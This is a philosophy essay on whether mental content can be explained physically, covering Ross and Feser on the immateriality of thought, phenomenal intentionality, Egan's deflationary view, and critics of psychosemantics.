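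Peter Dillard defended the denial in another way. *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser 2017) answers three objections from Dillard's *Ross revisited* (2014). One is that whether a sentence in a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with human thinking. Feser accepts that there could be facts about validity that don't depend on human thinking. But he replies that if thoughts were indeterminate, there would be no fact about whether anyone's thinking followed modus ponens or an invalid rival. Someone who denies premise 1 would then have to settle for reasoning that never goes wrong in any case a person could reach, which is weaker than validity but may be enough for rational belief.

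Dillard also borrows Quine's idea that people count as meaning the same thing if they don't find what each other says bizarre. Feser easily answers this with examples from logic. Beginners find it bizarre to infer that the sky is blue from "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue" and the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5, but the inference is valid. Many of them see nothing wrong with inferring that it is raining from the facts that rain wets the streets and that the streets are wet, though that inference is invalid.

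### Cells, falling bodies and calculators

Dillard's most interesting objection concerns premise 2. In mitosis, a cell divides and each new nucleus receives a copy of the parent's chromosomes. Dillard defines "schmitosis" as a process that matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. However often cells divide by mitosis, their divisions will also fit some version of schmitosis. But nobody concludes that there is no fact about which process cells undergo, or that the process involves something immaterial. Dillard infers that Ross has shown at most that physical facts do not let us *know* what someone is thinking.

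Feser replies that the cases are not parallel because thoughts have meaning and mitosis does not. This does little to defend premise 2, which Ross applied to every physical process, with or without meaning. Ross had a better answer. He accepted that benzene rings and carbon crystals have definite structures, but said that describing them requires mentioning the atoms or molecules that make them up. Mitosis could be definite in the same way, whereas addition is a pure function, which does not involve any particular kind of matter.

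The example still points to a weakness in the argument. Ross says that a falling body fits both the usual equation and some incompatible one, because the two may differ only about what the body *would* have done. They fit equally well only if the physical facts are limited to what actually happens. But claim (c) is that all the physical facts about the world fix content, and those facts include the laws of physics. If there is a law about how bodies would fall from any height, then an equation is false even if it goes wrong only for a height from which nothing ever falls. One law would then settle infinitely many cases that never arise, which is what Ross said nothing physical could do. Feser, who believes that physical things have real causal powers, answers that these powers only approximate ideal equations. But a body's behaviour could be definite even if no simple equation described it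 exactly.

Laws alone do not make a calculator add, however, because they imply that it would run out of memory or break down, so its dispositions do not match addition. *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (Dillard 2011) offers logic gates as physical devices with determinate functions. Feser makes a related point in reply, arguing that nothing in a circuit's physical properties shows whether it is a working and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind, because that depends on what its designer wanted. Brian Leftow suggested that a brain and its surroundings together might settle what the brain alone leaves open. Feser replies that the two are like one larger machine, and we can again ask which of its outputs are malfunctions.

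A physicalist must therefore idealise the dispositions, and needs a reason to ignore some limits and not others. Lewis's appeal to naturalness provides a reason by excluding the rivals to addition that the laws do not rule out.

Ross would object that this makes adding a matter of the best description, whereas he thinks the function must be wholly present in the single act. But a thing can fully have a property because of its relations to other things. For example, a dollar bill is a real dollar partly because of who printed it. Ross gives good reasons to think that a single act of adding must definitely be adding, but he does not show that what makes it adding must lie within the act.

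### Would the same puzzle affect immaterial thoughts?

Kripke's sceptic allows facts about Clara's mind as well as her body, so his argument seems to count against Ross as much as against physicalists. Feser answers that the sceptic's best arguments concern sensations and mental images, which Aristotelians regard as bodily. He compares acts of understanding with what scholastic logicians called formal signs. A formal sign has no nature apart from what it signifies, whereas smoke, a barber's pole and a written word are things in their own right that also signify something. If Clara's thought of addition is a formal sign, the sceptic cannot ask whether the same thought might have meant quus. Feser also argues that some signs must be formal, because otherwise every sign would need others to explain it, without end.

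This avoids the problem of two mental images that match exactly but are of different things, since formal signs with different contents could not match. But it describes a state that would answer the sceptic without explaining how anyone comes to be in it. Whatever Clara's mind is made of, her teachers gave her only finitely many examples, and something must explain why she acquired the sign for addition rather than the sign for a rival function. The state's being immaterial doesn't seem to help either. The state answers the sceptic because it could not have had any other content, and Feser would still have to show that no physical state, however complicated its relations to other things, could be like this.

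He accepts that some mystery may remain, but says mystery is better than incoherence. This defence works only if the alternatives are incoherent. Even if it is incoherent to deny that people add, a physicalist who appeals to laws and naturalness does not deny that they do.

Dillard's remaining objection is that immaterial thinking would make other people's thoughts unknowable. Feser replies that everyone faces the problem of other minds. He adds that he does not think zombies, which would be physically identical to people but lack consciousness, are possible. This remark is relevant to supervenience. If Ross is right that the physical facts leave open which function a person is following, claim (c) is false. But the conclusion that thinking is not a physical process does not by itself make (c) false. Someone could accept that conclusion and still hold that thoughts never differ without a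 physical difference, even though the physical facts do not explain those thoughts.

### Starting from experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality also think that causes, functions and behaviour are not enough to fix content, but they think consciousness supplies what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness that consists in what a person's experiences are like. On this view, anyone who has the experience of seeing a red cube automatically represents a red cube. A few defenders, including Angela Mendelovici, hold that all intentionality is of this kind. The more common view, held by John Searle, Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Adam Pautz, among others, is that any other intentionality derives at least partly from it.

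The view is most plausible for perception. Horgan and Tienson describe seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen appears to be at a certain place in the room. Charles Siewert adds that if it looks to someone as if there is something X-shaped in front of them, the way it looks to them is accurate or inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it first. Papineau disagrees. According to Mendelovici's *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2023), he thinks that the conscious features of an experience do not by themselves give it truth conditions.

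Brain-in-a-vat cases provide one argument for the theory. Suppose a woman is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, and one of Putnam's brains in vats is an exact duplicate of her brain. The duplicate seems to have matching experiences and to believe, falsely, that it is on a beach with a frappé. If so, causal links with beaches do not fix the belief's content, and experience is a natural candidate for what does.

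Putnam denied that such a brain could refer even to trees. Robert Wilson objects that many opponents of the theory will reject the intuition that the brain shares the woman's beliefs. That intuition is strongest about how things look. It is much less clear that a brain with no connection to any drink is thinking of frappés in particular rather than just something cold and sweet.

### From experience to particular things

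In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar says that a thought's content consists in how the thinker conceives things. On his view, a conscious state can purport to refer to something even if nothing is there. The thinker's relations to the surroundings supply any referent, but the inner content determines which relations matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Alice and Twin Alice, who have all the same experiences but different brothers, both called Bob. Each woman conceives of someone with certain characteristics, such as being called "Bob" by the people around her, and her surroundings determine which man that is. Farkas and David Pitt reject this second stage because they think narrow content is all a theory of intentionality needs.

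With this second stage, the theory still needs causal connections, including the chains of use that link a name to its bearer, but it could add a starting point for those chains. Kripke's account assumed that speakers intend to preserve a name's reference, and Devitt and Sterelny's assumed that someone who names a cat can already think of animals. If experience gave people these thoughts, neither assumption would lead to a regress. The theory must therefore explain how experience could make someone think of an animal, or of a name's earlier use, and not only of colours and shapes.

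Horgan and Tienson argue in stages that conscious experience can fix content. Two people with the same experiences throughout their lives would share perceptual contents, so they would share perceptual beliefs and, in turn, many beliefs about other things. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, contend that these arguments do not establish that experience and content match as the view requires. They see too little reason to think that experience determines even perceptual belief, and reason to doubt that it determines any content beyond perception.

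### What it is like to think of a rabbit

Another argument starts from the claim that thoughts are more determinate than physical facts can make them. George Graham, Horgan and Tienson say that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" is not like thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
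2. Physical facts could not fix them.
3. If physical facts could not, only the non-sensory experience of thinking could.
4. Therefore, the non-sensory experience of thinking fixes what people believe and mean.

Step 3 concerns cognitive phenomenology, which is whatever it is like to have a thought, apart from any images, sounds or bodily feelings that come with it. Horgan and Tienson's evidence includes the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. The inner sound may be the same both times, but they say the experience is different. Critics answer that images or feelings may account for the difference. Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was President, and had images of a speech on CNN. When he thought it again after doodling and wandering around the room, he noticed nothing distinctive.

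Mendelovici gives a case that holds images and words constant. Suppose a woman uses "megagon", the word for a figure with a million sides, to mean one with a thousand. She looks at a thousand-sided figure, someone else looks at a million-sided one, and each thinks "That's a megagon". Both figures look like circles, and both people have the same inner speech. If their experiences still differ, the difference probably comes from what they are thinking. But it is hard to be confident that their experiences differ, and if they don't, experience alone does not fix which figure each person has in mind.

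Pautz finds problems with all three premises. Horgan and Graham call determinacy obvious, but exact duplicates of them who lacked cognitive phenomenology would say the same. On Horgan and Graham's view, these duplicates would be wrong, so introspection is not a safe guide. Pautz says they defend premise 2 without giving a general reason why physicalist theories must fail or ruling the theories out one by one. In premise 3, they ignore the possibility that having a certain content is a basic fact that does not depend on consciousness, and they largely ignore sensory experience.

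White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls earlier claims that consciousness makes content determinate "largely programmatic" and tries to improve on them in the case of perception. White argues that attention, and the principles by which people see parts as belonging to a whole, affect what an experience is like in ways that help to determine its content. This could explain why a hunter who attends to a whole rabbit sees it as a rabbit and not as a collection of parts, but it does not explain how anyone means addition, because nobody perceives all the sums.

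### Beliefs without experience

Most people believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, but few were thinking about it. Such a belief does not seem to involve any experience. Searle treats unconscious beliefs as dispositions to have conscious thoughts. He argues that every belief presents its object in a particular way, for example as Superman rather than as Clark Kent, and that nothing unconscious could settle which way. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of presenting an object in a particular way already includes consciousness.

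Searle's account also has trouble with people who misjudge themselves. A man may sincerely think he is not sexist whenever the question arises, yet behave in plainly sexist ways. We would normally say that he has sexist beliefs, but his dispositions to conscious thought suggest otherwise. Mendelovici, Pitt and Galen Strawson avoid such cases by denying that unconscious beliefs have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the dispute may be partly about words, since most of these philosophers agree that people have the relevant dispositions.

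Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would be disposed to give it. The content therefore comes from the interpreter's conscious thoughts. Like earlier interpretationist theories, this one needs an account of what makes one interpretation better than another, and making the interpreter conscious does not provide it.

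Unconscious visual processing raises a different problem. Scientists routinely describe parts of the visual system as representing edges or movement, although nobody is aware of these states. Mendelovici and others say it can be useful to treat the states *as if* they had content. On their view, the frog's signal that started the dispute between Millikan and Neander represents nothing unless it is conscious. Pitt and David Bourget suggest that some unconscious states may have an experiential character that people do not notice, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

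Thoughts about democracy or square roots are conscious, but they may come with only a few words or a vague image. Pitt, Horgan and Tienson think that the experience of having such thoughts is rich enough to fix their content. Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici disagree. Loar thinks that much of a thought's content comes from its connections with other thoughts, and that the network as a whole gets its content from experience. This is more plausible than the view that each abstract thought has its own distinctive feel. But it makes much of a thought's content depend on those connections, and Clara's connections between "plus" and her other thoughts are as finite as her past answers.

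### How could a feeling choose plus?

Kripke argued that Clara could not use a feeling that accompanied the word "plus" to work out what to answer. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality reply that he had the wrong kind of experience in mind. They think the experience of understanding "plus" is about addition in the way that an experience of seeing a cube is about a cube, whereas a headache is not about anything. When asked how an experience can be about addition, Strawson says that it "just can."

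Pautz argues that this solves the problem only by assuming an unexplained fact. Suppose the experience of thinking that two plus two is four is a certain pattern of activity in the brain. That pattern could presumably occur for a few seconds in a baby who cannot count, but the baby would not be thinking about addition. Suppose instead that the experience is the way a brain state interacts with the world and with other states. The theory can then use only the same facts as Fodor's and Lewis's theories, and it has the same problems with error and finitude. If the experience is neither of these, there must be a basic principle that links some physical state with the experience of meaning plus rather than quus. Pautz does not think this refutes the view, but he sees it as a strong reason to prefer a theory without such principles.

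Pautz also imagines a case in which only the supposed experience changes. Elmer, out hunting, looks at a whole rabbit, says "There's a rabbit" and wants to cook it. His experience of thinking about rabbits is then replaced with the experience of thinking about undetached rabbit parts, while his sensations, words and behaviour stay the same. The theory implies that Elmer is now thinking about rabbit parts, even while he insists that he means the whole rabbit. Pautz finds this absurd. A defender could say that the change is impossible, but would then need to explain why two distinct kinds of experience can't vary independently.

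Pautz thinks that sensory experience is the source of all determinate content. He builds on Lewis's version of interpretationism. Suppose Karl sees a round object and reaches for it. His movement fits the interpretation that he wants something round, but also the interpretation that he wants a saucer of mud and believes one is in front of him. The mud interpretation is worse because it makes Karl's belief unreasonable given his evidence. But what Karl has evidence for depends on what his experiences represent, which Lewis never fully explained in physical terms. Pautz therefore takes the content of sensory experience as the starting point.

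This theory is more economical because it needs no special experience for each thought, and it also covers unconscious beliefs. But to select addition over quus, Pautz relies on Lewis's principle that, given the same evidence, it is more reasonable to have thoughts about natural properties and functions, rather than on sensory experience. A physicalist who accepts this principle can use it without giving consciousness any special role.

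### Whether consciousness is physical

Phenomenal intentionality is compatible with claim (c) if the physical facts fix all the facts about consciousness. It is also compatible with claim (b), that a thinker's present intrinsic physical properties fix content, if consciousness depends only on those properties. Two intrinsic duplicates would then share all the content that comes from experience, though they could still refer to different things in their surroundings. Kriegel is attracted to a theory that explains consciousness in terms of what inner states track. Such a theory might even satisfy claim (d), which requires an account in non-semantic, non-mental terms.

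Defenders who rely on the argument from determinacy have less choice. Its second premise is that all the physical facts leave content unsettled. If consciousness settles it, the physical facts cannot fix everything about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument therefore implies a form of dualism about consciousness, and Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept that it might. A dualist could still suppose that laws of nature tie each experience to a state of the brain. Physically identical people would then have the same thoughts as long as those laws held, but claim (c) would still be false, because it has to be true whatever the laws are.

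## What a naturalistic theory must achieve, and whether content is needed

Graham, Horgan and Tienson argue that consciousness must fix what people mean because physical facts cannot. The claim about physical facts is appealing largely because so many physicalist theories do not quite work. Fodor feared that if nobody can fit content into a physicalist picture of the world, nothing might have content, and no one might ever have believed or wanted anything. He thought the collapse of everyday psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". How much the theories' failures prove depends on what the theories were supposed to achieve.

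### Senses of "naturalising"

Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that Fodor's fear rests on a confusion. They find no sense of "naturalising" in which there is reason to expect that content can't be naturalised and in which this failure would show that thoughts are unreal, that they cause nothing, or that no laws apply to them.

Naturalising content might mean defining it in non-semantic, non-mental terms. Perhaps no one can do this, but Fodor himself held that hardly any of the half million or so entries in the *Oxford English Dictionary* can be defined, apart from "bachelor", some technical terms and a few others. Pigs exist even though nobody has managed to define "pig", so the lack of a definition wouldn't show that content doesn't exist.

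A theory might instead identify the hidden nature of representation, as chemists did for water. But cars, wars and famines exist and have effects without having a hidden nature for scientists to discover.

The third sense is supervenience. If content does not supervene on a thinker's present intrinsic physical properties, claim (b) is false, but Stich and Laurence think this does not threaten thoughts. In their view, a molecule on Mars that matched HIV atom for atom would not be HIV unless it shared an ancestry with the virus on Earth. HIV is still real, and there may well be a law that it destroys certain immune cells. They make the same point about a world that matches the present one exactly but came into existence a few seconds ago. Laurence's counterpart there has no beliefs about Julius Caesar, because Caesar never existed in that world, but this gives Laurence no reason to doubt that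 he has such beliefs himself.

None of this bears on claim (c), that all the physical facts about the world, including its past, fix content. Stich and Laurence consider a world that matches ours in every nonintentional respect, but in which the American politician Dan Quayle is a mindless organic robot, and they find no contradiction in it. Claim (c) would be false only if such a world were possible in the stronger sense that physicalists have in mind. Stich and Laurence say they will not take that possibility seriously until someone gives a plausible argument for it. Ross's argument and the argument from determinacy are attempts to provide such an argument.

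If either argument succeeded, thoughts would still exist, but they would not be wholly physical. Only someone more certain of physicalism than of having beliefs would face Fodor's catastrophe. Stephen Schiffer came close to this position when he wrote that we should not accept semantic facts unless physical facts completely determine them.

Fodor came to prefer an option between a definition and bare supervenience. In 1984 he had asked for conditions that were both necessary and sufficient for one thing to represent another, but by 1987 he asked only for sufficient ones. Stich and Laurence point out that this requirement is too easy to meet. For example, if a sound is Laurence's most recent utterance of "Madonna is daring", then it is about Madonna. This gives a sufficient condition in non-semantic terms but doesn't explain why the sound is about her.

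*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) gives a better standard. A naturalistic theory should help to explain content by connecting it with non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative properties, and should at least be compatible with content supervening on the physical. The connections may have exceptions, as those between biology and chemistry do. This standard is a reasonable reading of claim (d), that someone could state how physical facts fix content. It rules out the remark about Madonna without demanding more of psychology than of other sciences.

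### Unicorns, numbers and tomorrow

Any theory that ties content to relations has to deal with thoughts about things that do not exist. Chisholm's *Intentional Inexistence* (1957) turns this difficulty into a test for sentences. "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub. Neither "Diogenes looked for an honest man" nor its denial implies that there are honest men, or that there are none. Sitting in something is a physical relation, which requires both the sitter and the thing sat in to exist, but looking for something does not seem to require that the thing exists.

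Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims:

- People sometimes think about things that do not exist.
- Thinking about something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
- A relation can hold only between things that exist.

Marchesi rejects the third and argues that the existing arguments for it are inadequate. Physicalists have usually found it easier to modify the second. On their view, a thought about unicorns gets its content from relations to things that do exist.

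Biological functions give naturalistic theories part of what they need. The claim that a frog's signal is supposed to occur when food is near implies neither that food is near nor that it isn't, so a claim about the frog's evolutionary history can pass Chisholm's test. But this explanation relies on the frog's ancestors having encountered food, and it is harder to extend to other things people think about. Unicorns have never existed, and neither numbers nor future events have ever affected anyone. Democracies do affect people, but they have no characteristic look or sound that could regularly trigger an inner state. Quarks affect everyone all the time, whether or not anyone is thinking about them.

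The usual answer is that only basic concepts get their content directly from causes or functions, and people build other concepts out of these. A unicorn is a horse with a horn, tomorrow is the day after this one, and a quark is whatever plays a certain role in a theory of matter. So a person needs the right relations only to horses and horns to think of a unicorn.

This answer brings back the demand for definitions. If *democracy* is a complex concept, we should be able to say what it consists of, but attempts to do this for ordinary concepts nearly always fail. Shea adds that, according to cognitive psychologists, the concepts people use rarely work like definitions. People rely more on lists of typical features and on remembered examples, such as Lassie for dogs. These explain how people classify things but not what their concepts refer to. Someone may recognise democracies by their elections,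 but a dictatorship that holds rigged elections is not a democracy.

The content of a concept such as *democracy* might depend instead on its connections to other concepts, such as *vote* and *government*. If every connection counts, any difference in two people's beliefs about democracy could give them different concepts of it. If only some count, a theorist has to say which, and Shea thinks philosophers have had little success with this, except perhaps for logical words. Fodor, by contrast, denied that most concepts expressed by a single word have any relevant parts. That makes it hard to explain how anyone could learn them, and he concluded that they are innate.

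Kripke's account of names suggests a less demanding method of construction. Physicists could use a description to introduce "quark", as an astronomer did for "Neptune", without making the description the word's definition. The description would only have to pick out the right things once. This works less well for numbers, since a description like "the number after two" already contains the concept of a number.

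According to *Difficulties for Psychosemantics*, the philosopher William Lycan puts abstract concepts first among four problems that he says nobody talks about. Another is metaphor, which he finds in nearly every thought. For example, someone who thinks that an argument has collapsed is not thinking of anything falling down, so adding up the literal contents of the simpler concepts would give the wrong content for the thought.

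### Does content do any work?

Even if a theory handled all these cases, content might still explain nothing. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) quotes Dretske's comparison of a belief to a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that is irrelevant to why the window broke. A belief moves a person's muscles through its neural properties, so its distant causes and evolutionary history seem just as irrelevant to what the person does.

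Fodor built this worry into an argument about how psychologists should classify mental states, a position known as methodological individualism. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, examines the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its own microstructure.
3. Putnam's twins have the same microstructure.
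4. Therefore, a scientific psychology would classify their mental states together.

Fodor supported it with an absurd example from physics. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle whenever a certain dime of his was heads up, and a T-particle whenever it was tails up. Turning over the dime then changes every particle from one kind to the other. No physicist would adopt this classification, because the change makes no difference to what the particles can do. Fodor thought it was the same kind of mistake to classify the twins' thoughts differently.

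Egan rejects premise 2 as a rule for science. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins. If animals just like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. She also describes two identical answering machines that produce the same sounds. One, made for single people, plays "I love you", and the other, at the Isle of View Hotel, plays the hotel's name. Linguists would count these as different messages without supposing that the hotel has some strange influence on the circuits. In her view, H-particles are a bad idea because they explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain.

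The same question arises about wide content, which intrinsic duplicates need not share. Egan borrows an example from Loar in which someone reads a diary that may come from Earth or from Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader understands why the writer stayed on the beach without knowing which liquid was rough. Egan concludes that psychology does not have to ignore a thinker's surroundings but probably will.

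The diary shows that wide content adds little to an explanation of why someone stayed on the beach, but it adds more to an explanation of success. Shea accepts that a complete causal account of a system's inner changes and bodily movements need not mention content. But that account would be the same wherever the system was, so it leaves out how the system deals with the things around it. In Lalor's example, a man wants charcoal briquettes for his grill but could not recognise one. He finds a dealer in the telephone directory and buys what the dealer tells him are briquettes. If he had gone to another shop, his movements would have been different, but he would still have come home with briquettes. The content of his desire captures this regularity, which a description of his muscle movements would miss.

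Dretske answered that content explains why a type of inner state came to cause a type of behaviour, through evolution or learning, even if it does not explain any single movement. Lalor thinks this concedes too much, because it leaves content with no causal role on any particular occasion. Swampman, the replica of Davidson with no past, suggests that Dretske was nearer the truth about historical content. Put in the same town with the same directory, Swampman would also come home with briquettes, because success that day would depend on his present make-up and surroundings. Davidson's history explains why his inner states suit his surroundings, whereas Swampman's would suit them only by luck.

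### Dennett on deeper facts

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by requiring less of a theory of content. In Dennett's vending machine example, only the purposes of the machine's owners and users determine which coins it accepts by mistake. He applies the same reasoning to people, with natural selection in place of the owners. But natural selection has no intentions, so when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, Dennett holds that neither is the true one. If nothing else determines what a brain state is for, its meaning is also indeterminate.

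Dennett illustrates this with a tribe who use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All of it so far has been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means gaseous hydrocarbons, which include both gases. Methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are both natural kinds, and Dennett supposes that nothing in the tribe's past or present dispositions favours either reading. Lessons in chemistry would make them choose, but he sees no reason to think they had already meant one or the other.

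This verdict about "glug" is persuasive, and it casts doubt on the assumption that Oscar's "water" must have had one exact reference in 1750. But it still leaves the tribe's word with a good deal of content. Nobody could reasonably interpret "glug" as a word for trees, because the tribe's contact with the gas rules that out. A physicalist can agree with Dennett that no fact settles whether "glug" refers to methane or to gaseous hydrocarbons, and still look for a theory that explains why it doesn't refer to trees.

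### Content as a gloss

Egan goes further in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Most naturalistic theories try to find a relation between the mind and what it represents, such as yesterday's tennis final, Aristotle or unicorns (the examples are from New Books Network's *Deflating Mental Representation*). Egan recommends giving up the search. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that calling a brain state a representation does not presuppose any special relation to what it represents, and that the same kind of state could have had different content or none. She thinks people attribute content because doing so is useful.

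Her main example is early vision. In David Marr's theory, part of the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and produces the rate at which intensity changes across it. This describes a causal process mathematically. The theory also includes facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan thinks the mathematical description and these facts together explain how the system helps an animal find edges. She treats the further claim that a state *represents* an edge as a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the original question of how animals see. The gloss also lets researchers call some of the system's responses correct and others mistaken.

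Her view gives a simple answer to the dispute about what the frog's signal means. A researcher who studies the frog's place in its environment may say *fly*, one who studies how the frog survives may say *food*, and one who studies the mechanism may say *small, dark, moving thing*. None of them has overlooked a fact that would prove the others wrong.

A reader called Wolfgang objected that a theorist who sets out to explain a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog. Egan replied that a question stated in terms of content can have an answer that doesn't mention content. She seems right, since a physiologist's explanation of how someone tells a joke need not be funny. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, raises a harder question about Egan's comparison of beliefs with temperatures. Saying that something is at 20°C places its temperature on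 a scale without implying that it contains a number. But saying that a woman believes it is raining picks out whatever makes her fetch an umbrella, and Orlandi asks why it does so reliably if she has no real relation to a representation of rain. Uncertainty about exactly what a toad's neurons represent also does not show that they represent nothing. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find it uncomfortable to combine realism about the vehicles of content with pragmatism about the content itself.

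Egan's account works best for brain states that scientists study from outside. A gloss serves someone's purposes, and a purpose is a state with content. Egan extends her view to everyday beliefs and desires, so the scientist's purposes have content only relative to a further gloss. This resembles the regress that arose when a picture's content depended on an interpreter. Egan could answer that the scientist's purposes are causal states too, and that the gloss is useful whether or not anyone describes them. But she would then need to explain, without mentioning content, what makes one gloss more useful than another.

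### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that only people who take part in social practices have mental states with content. They accept that a frog's states respond to flies, and that selection favoured those states for guiding its tongue. They think this makes the states directed at flies, but does not make them represent the world as being a certain way. They call the problem of getting from directedness to content the hard problem of content, and think that functions and correlations can never solve it.

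Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection combines two requirements, one of which is that a state with content can be true or false. They argue that Millikan's theory already meets this requirement because it bases content on what each particular bee dance is *supposed* to correspond to, given how bees evolved to produce and respond to dances. It does not build content from correlations, which hold between types of event, such as bee dances in general and food locations in general. A dance that sends bees to an empty field fails to correspond to any food, however reliable other dances are.

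The other requirement is that a state must present its object in a particular way, as "Hesperus" presents Venus as the evening star. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to meet this requirement, on the grounds that Millikan explains such cases without appealing to ways of presenting an object. Their reply is enough to defend content in bees, which don't need two names for one object. It defends content in human thought only if Millikan's explanation succeeds. Hutto and Myin also face a version of their own problem, because they have to explain how creatures whose states have no content could set up practices that give their words and thoughts content.

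### How philosophers judge the record

Psychosemantics is the search for what gives mental states their content. Lycan, a materialist, is one of its harshest critics. He writes in *Giving Dualism its Due* that the "dismal failure of all materialist psychosemantics" now gives dualism a better argument than conscious experience does. But philosophers have also failed to define knowledge, causes and laws, and few conclude that these are immaterial. For Lycan's argument to succeed, content would have to resist explanation in some way that other hard subjects do not.

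In an online discussion, Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan wrote that no existing theory picks out content as exact as people assume their thoughts have, and that minor changes would not help. Daniel Weiskopf agreed, and thought that the gavagai problem could be solved only with strong and arguably non-naturalistic assumptions about which properties can enter into content. Dan Ryder answered that a modest assumption was enough. He argued that protons, not undetached parts of protons, attract electrons, and that evolution likewise selected a visual system for tracking objects, not undetached parts of them. Weiskopf and Ryder largely agree about what a solution requires, but they disagree about whether a naturalist may assume that some ways of dividing up the world are objectively better than others. Putnam and Lewis disagreed about this too.

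Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more neutral. He writes that nobody is close to a complete theory, and that it is not obvious whether one is possible. Theories based on information suit perception but do less well with concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on how a system uses its states handle these concepts better but often leave content indeterminate. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches, and he expects at least partial theories to succeed.

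Scientists use the word "representation" in several ways. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) recorded, the philosopher Luis Favela wondered whether neuroscientists know what they mean by it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. In the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. In the third, the system must actually use the information.

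Baker and colleagues think each use suits some kinds of research, but they acknowledge that the first has limits. It cannot determine whether a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, since the cell's activity correlates with all three. It also cannot account for error. People who put on glasses that reverse left and right will reach the wrong way, although their visual states carry as much information as before. So a neuroscientist who reports that some cells represent edges may be claiming much less than a philosopher's theory of content is meant to explain.

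Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories take for granted a system that already represents things. They explain what a state represents, or how representing relates to natural properties, but not how a physical system first came to represent anything. Wu's example is Dretske's account of learning, on which a state acquires the function of indicating something only in a system that already has a suitable causal organisation. This does not show that the account is circular, because a system can have a causal organisation without representing anything, as a heart does. Wu would have to show that the organisation a learner needs already includes content. Millikan's producers and consumers do not seem to need content, since she describes them by what they did and why they spread.
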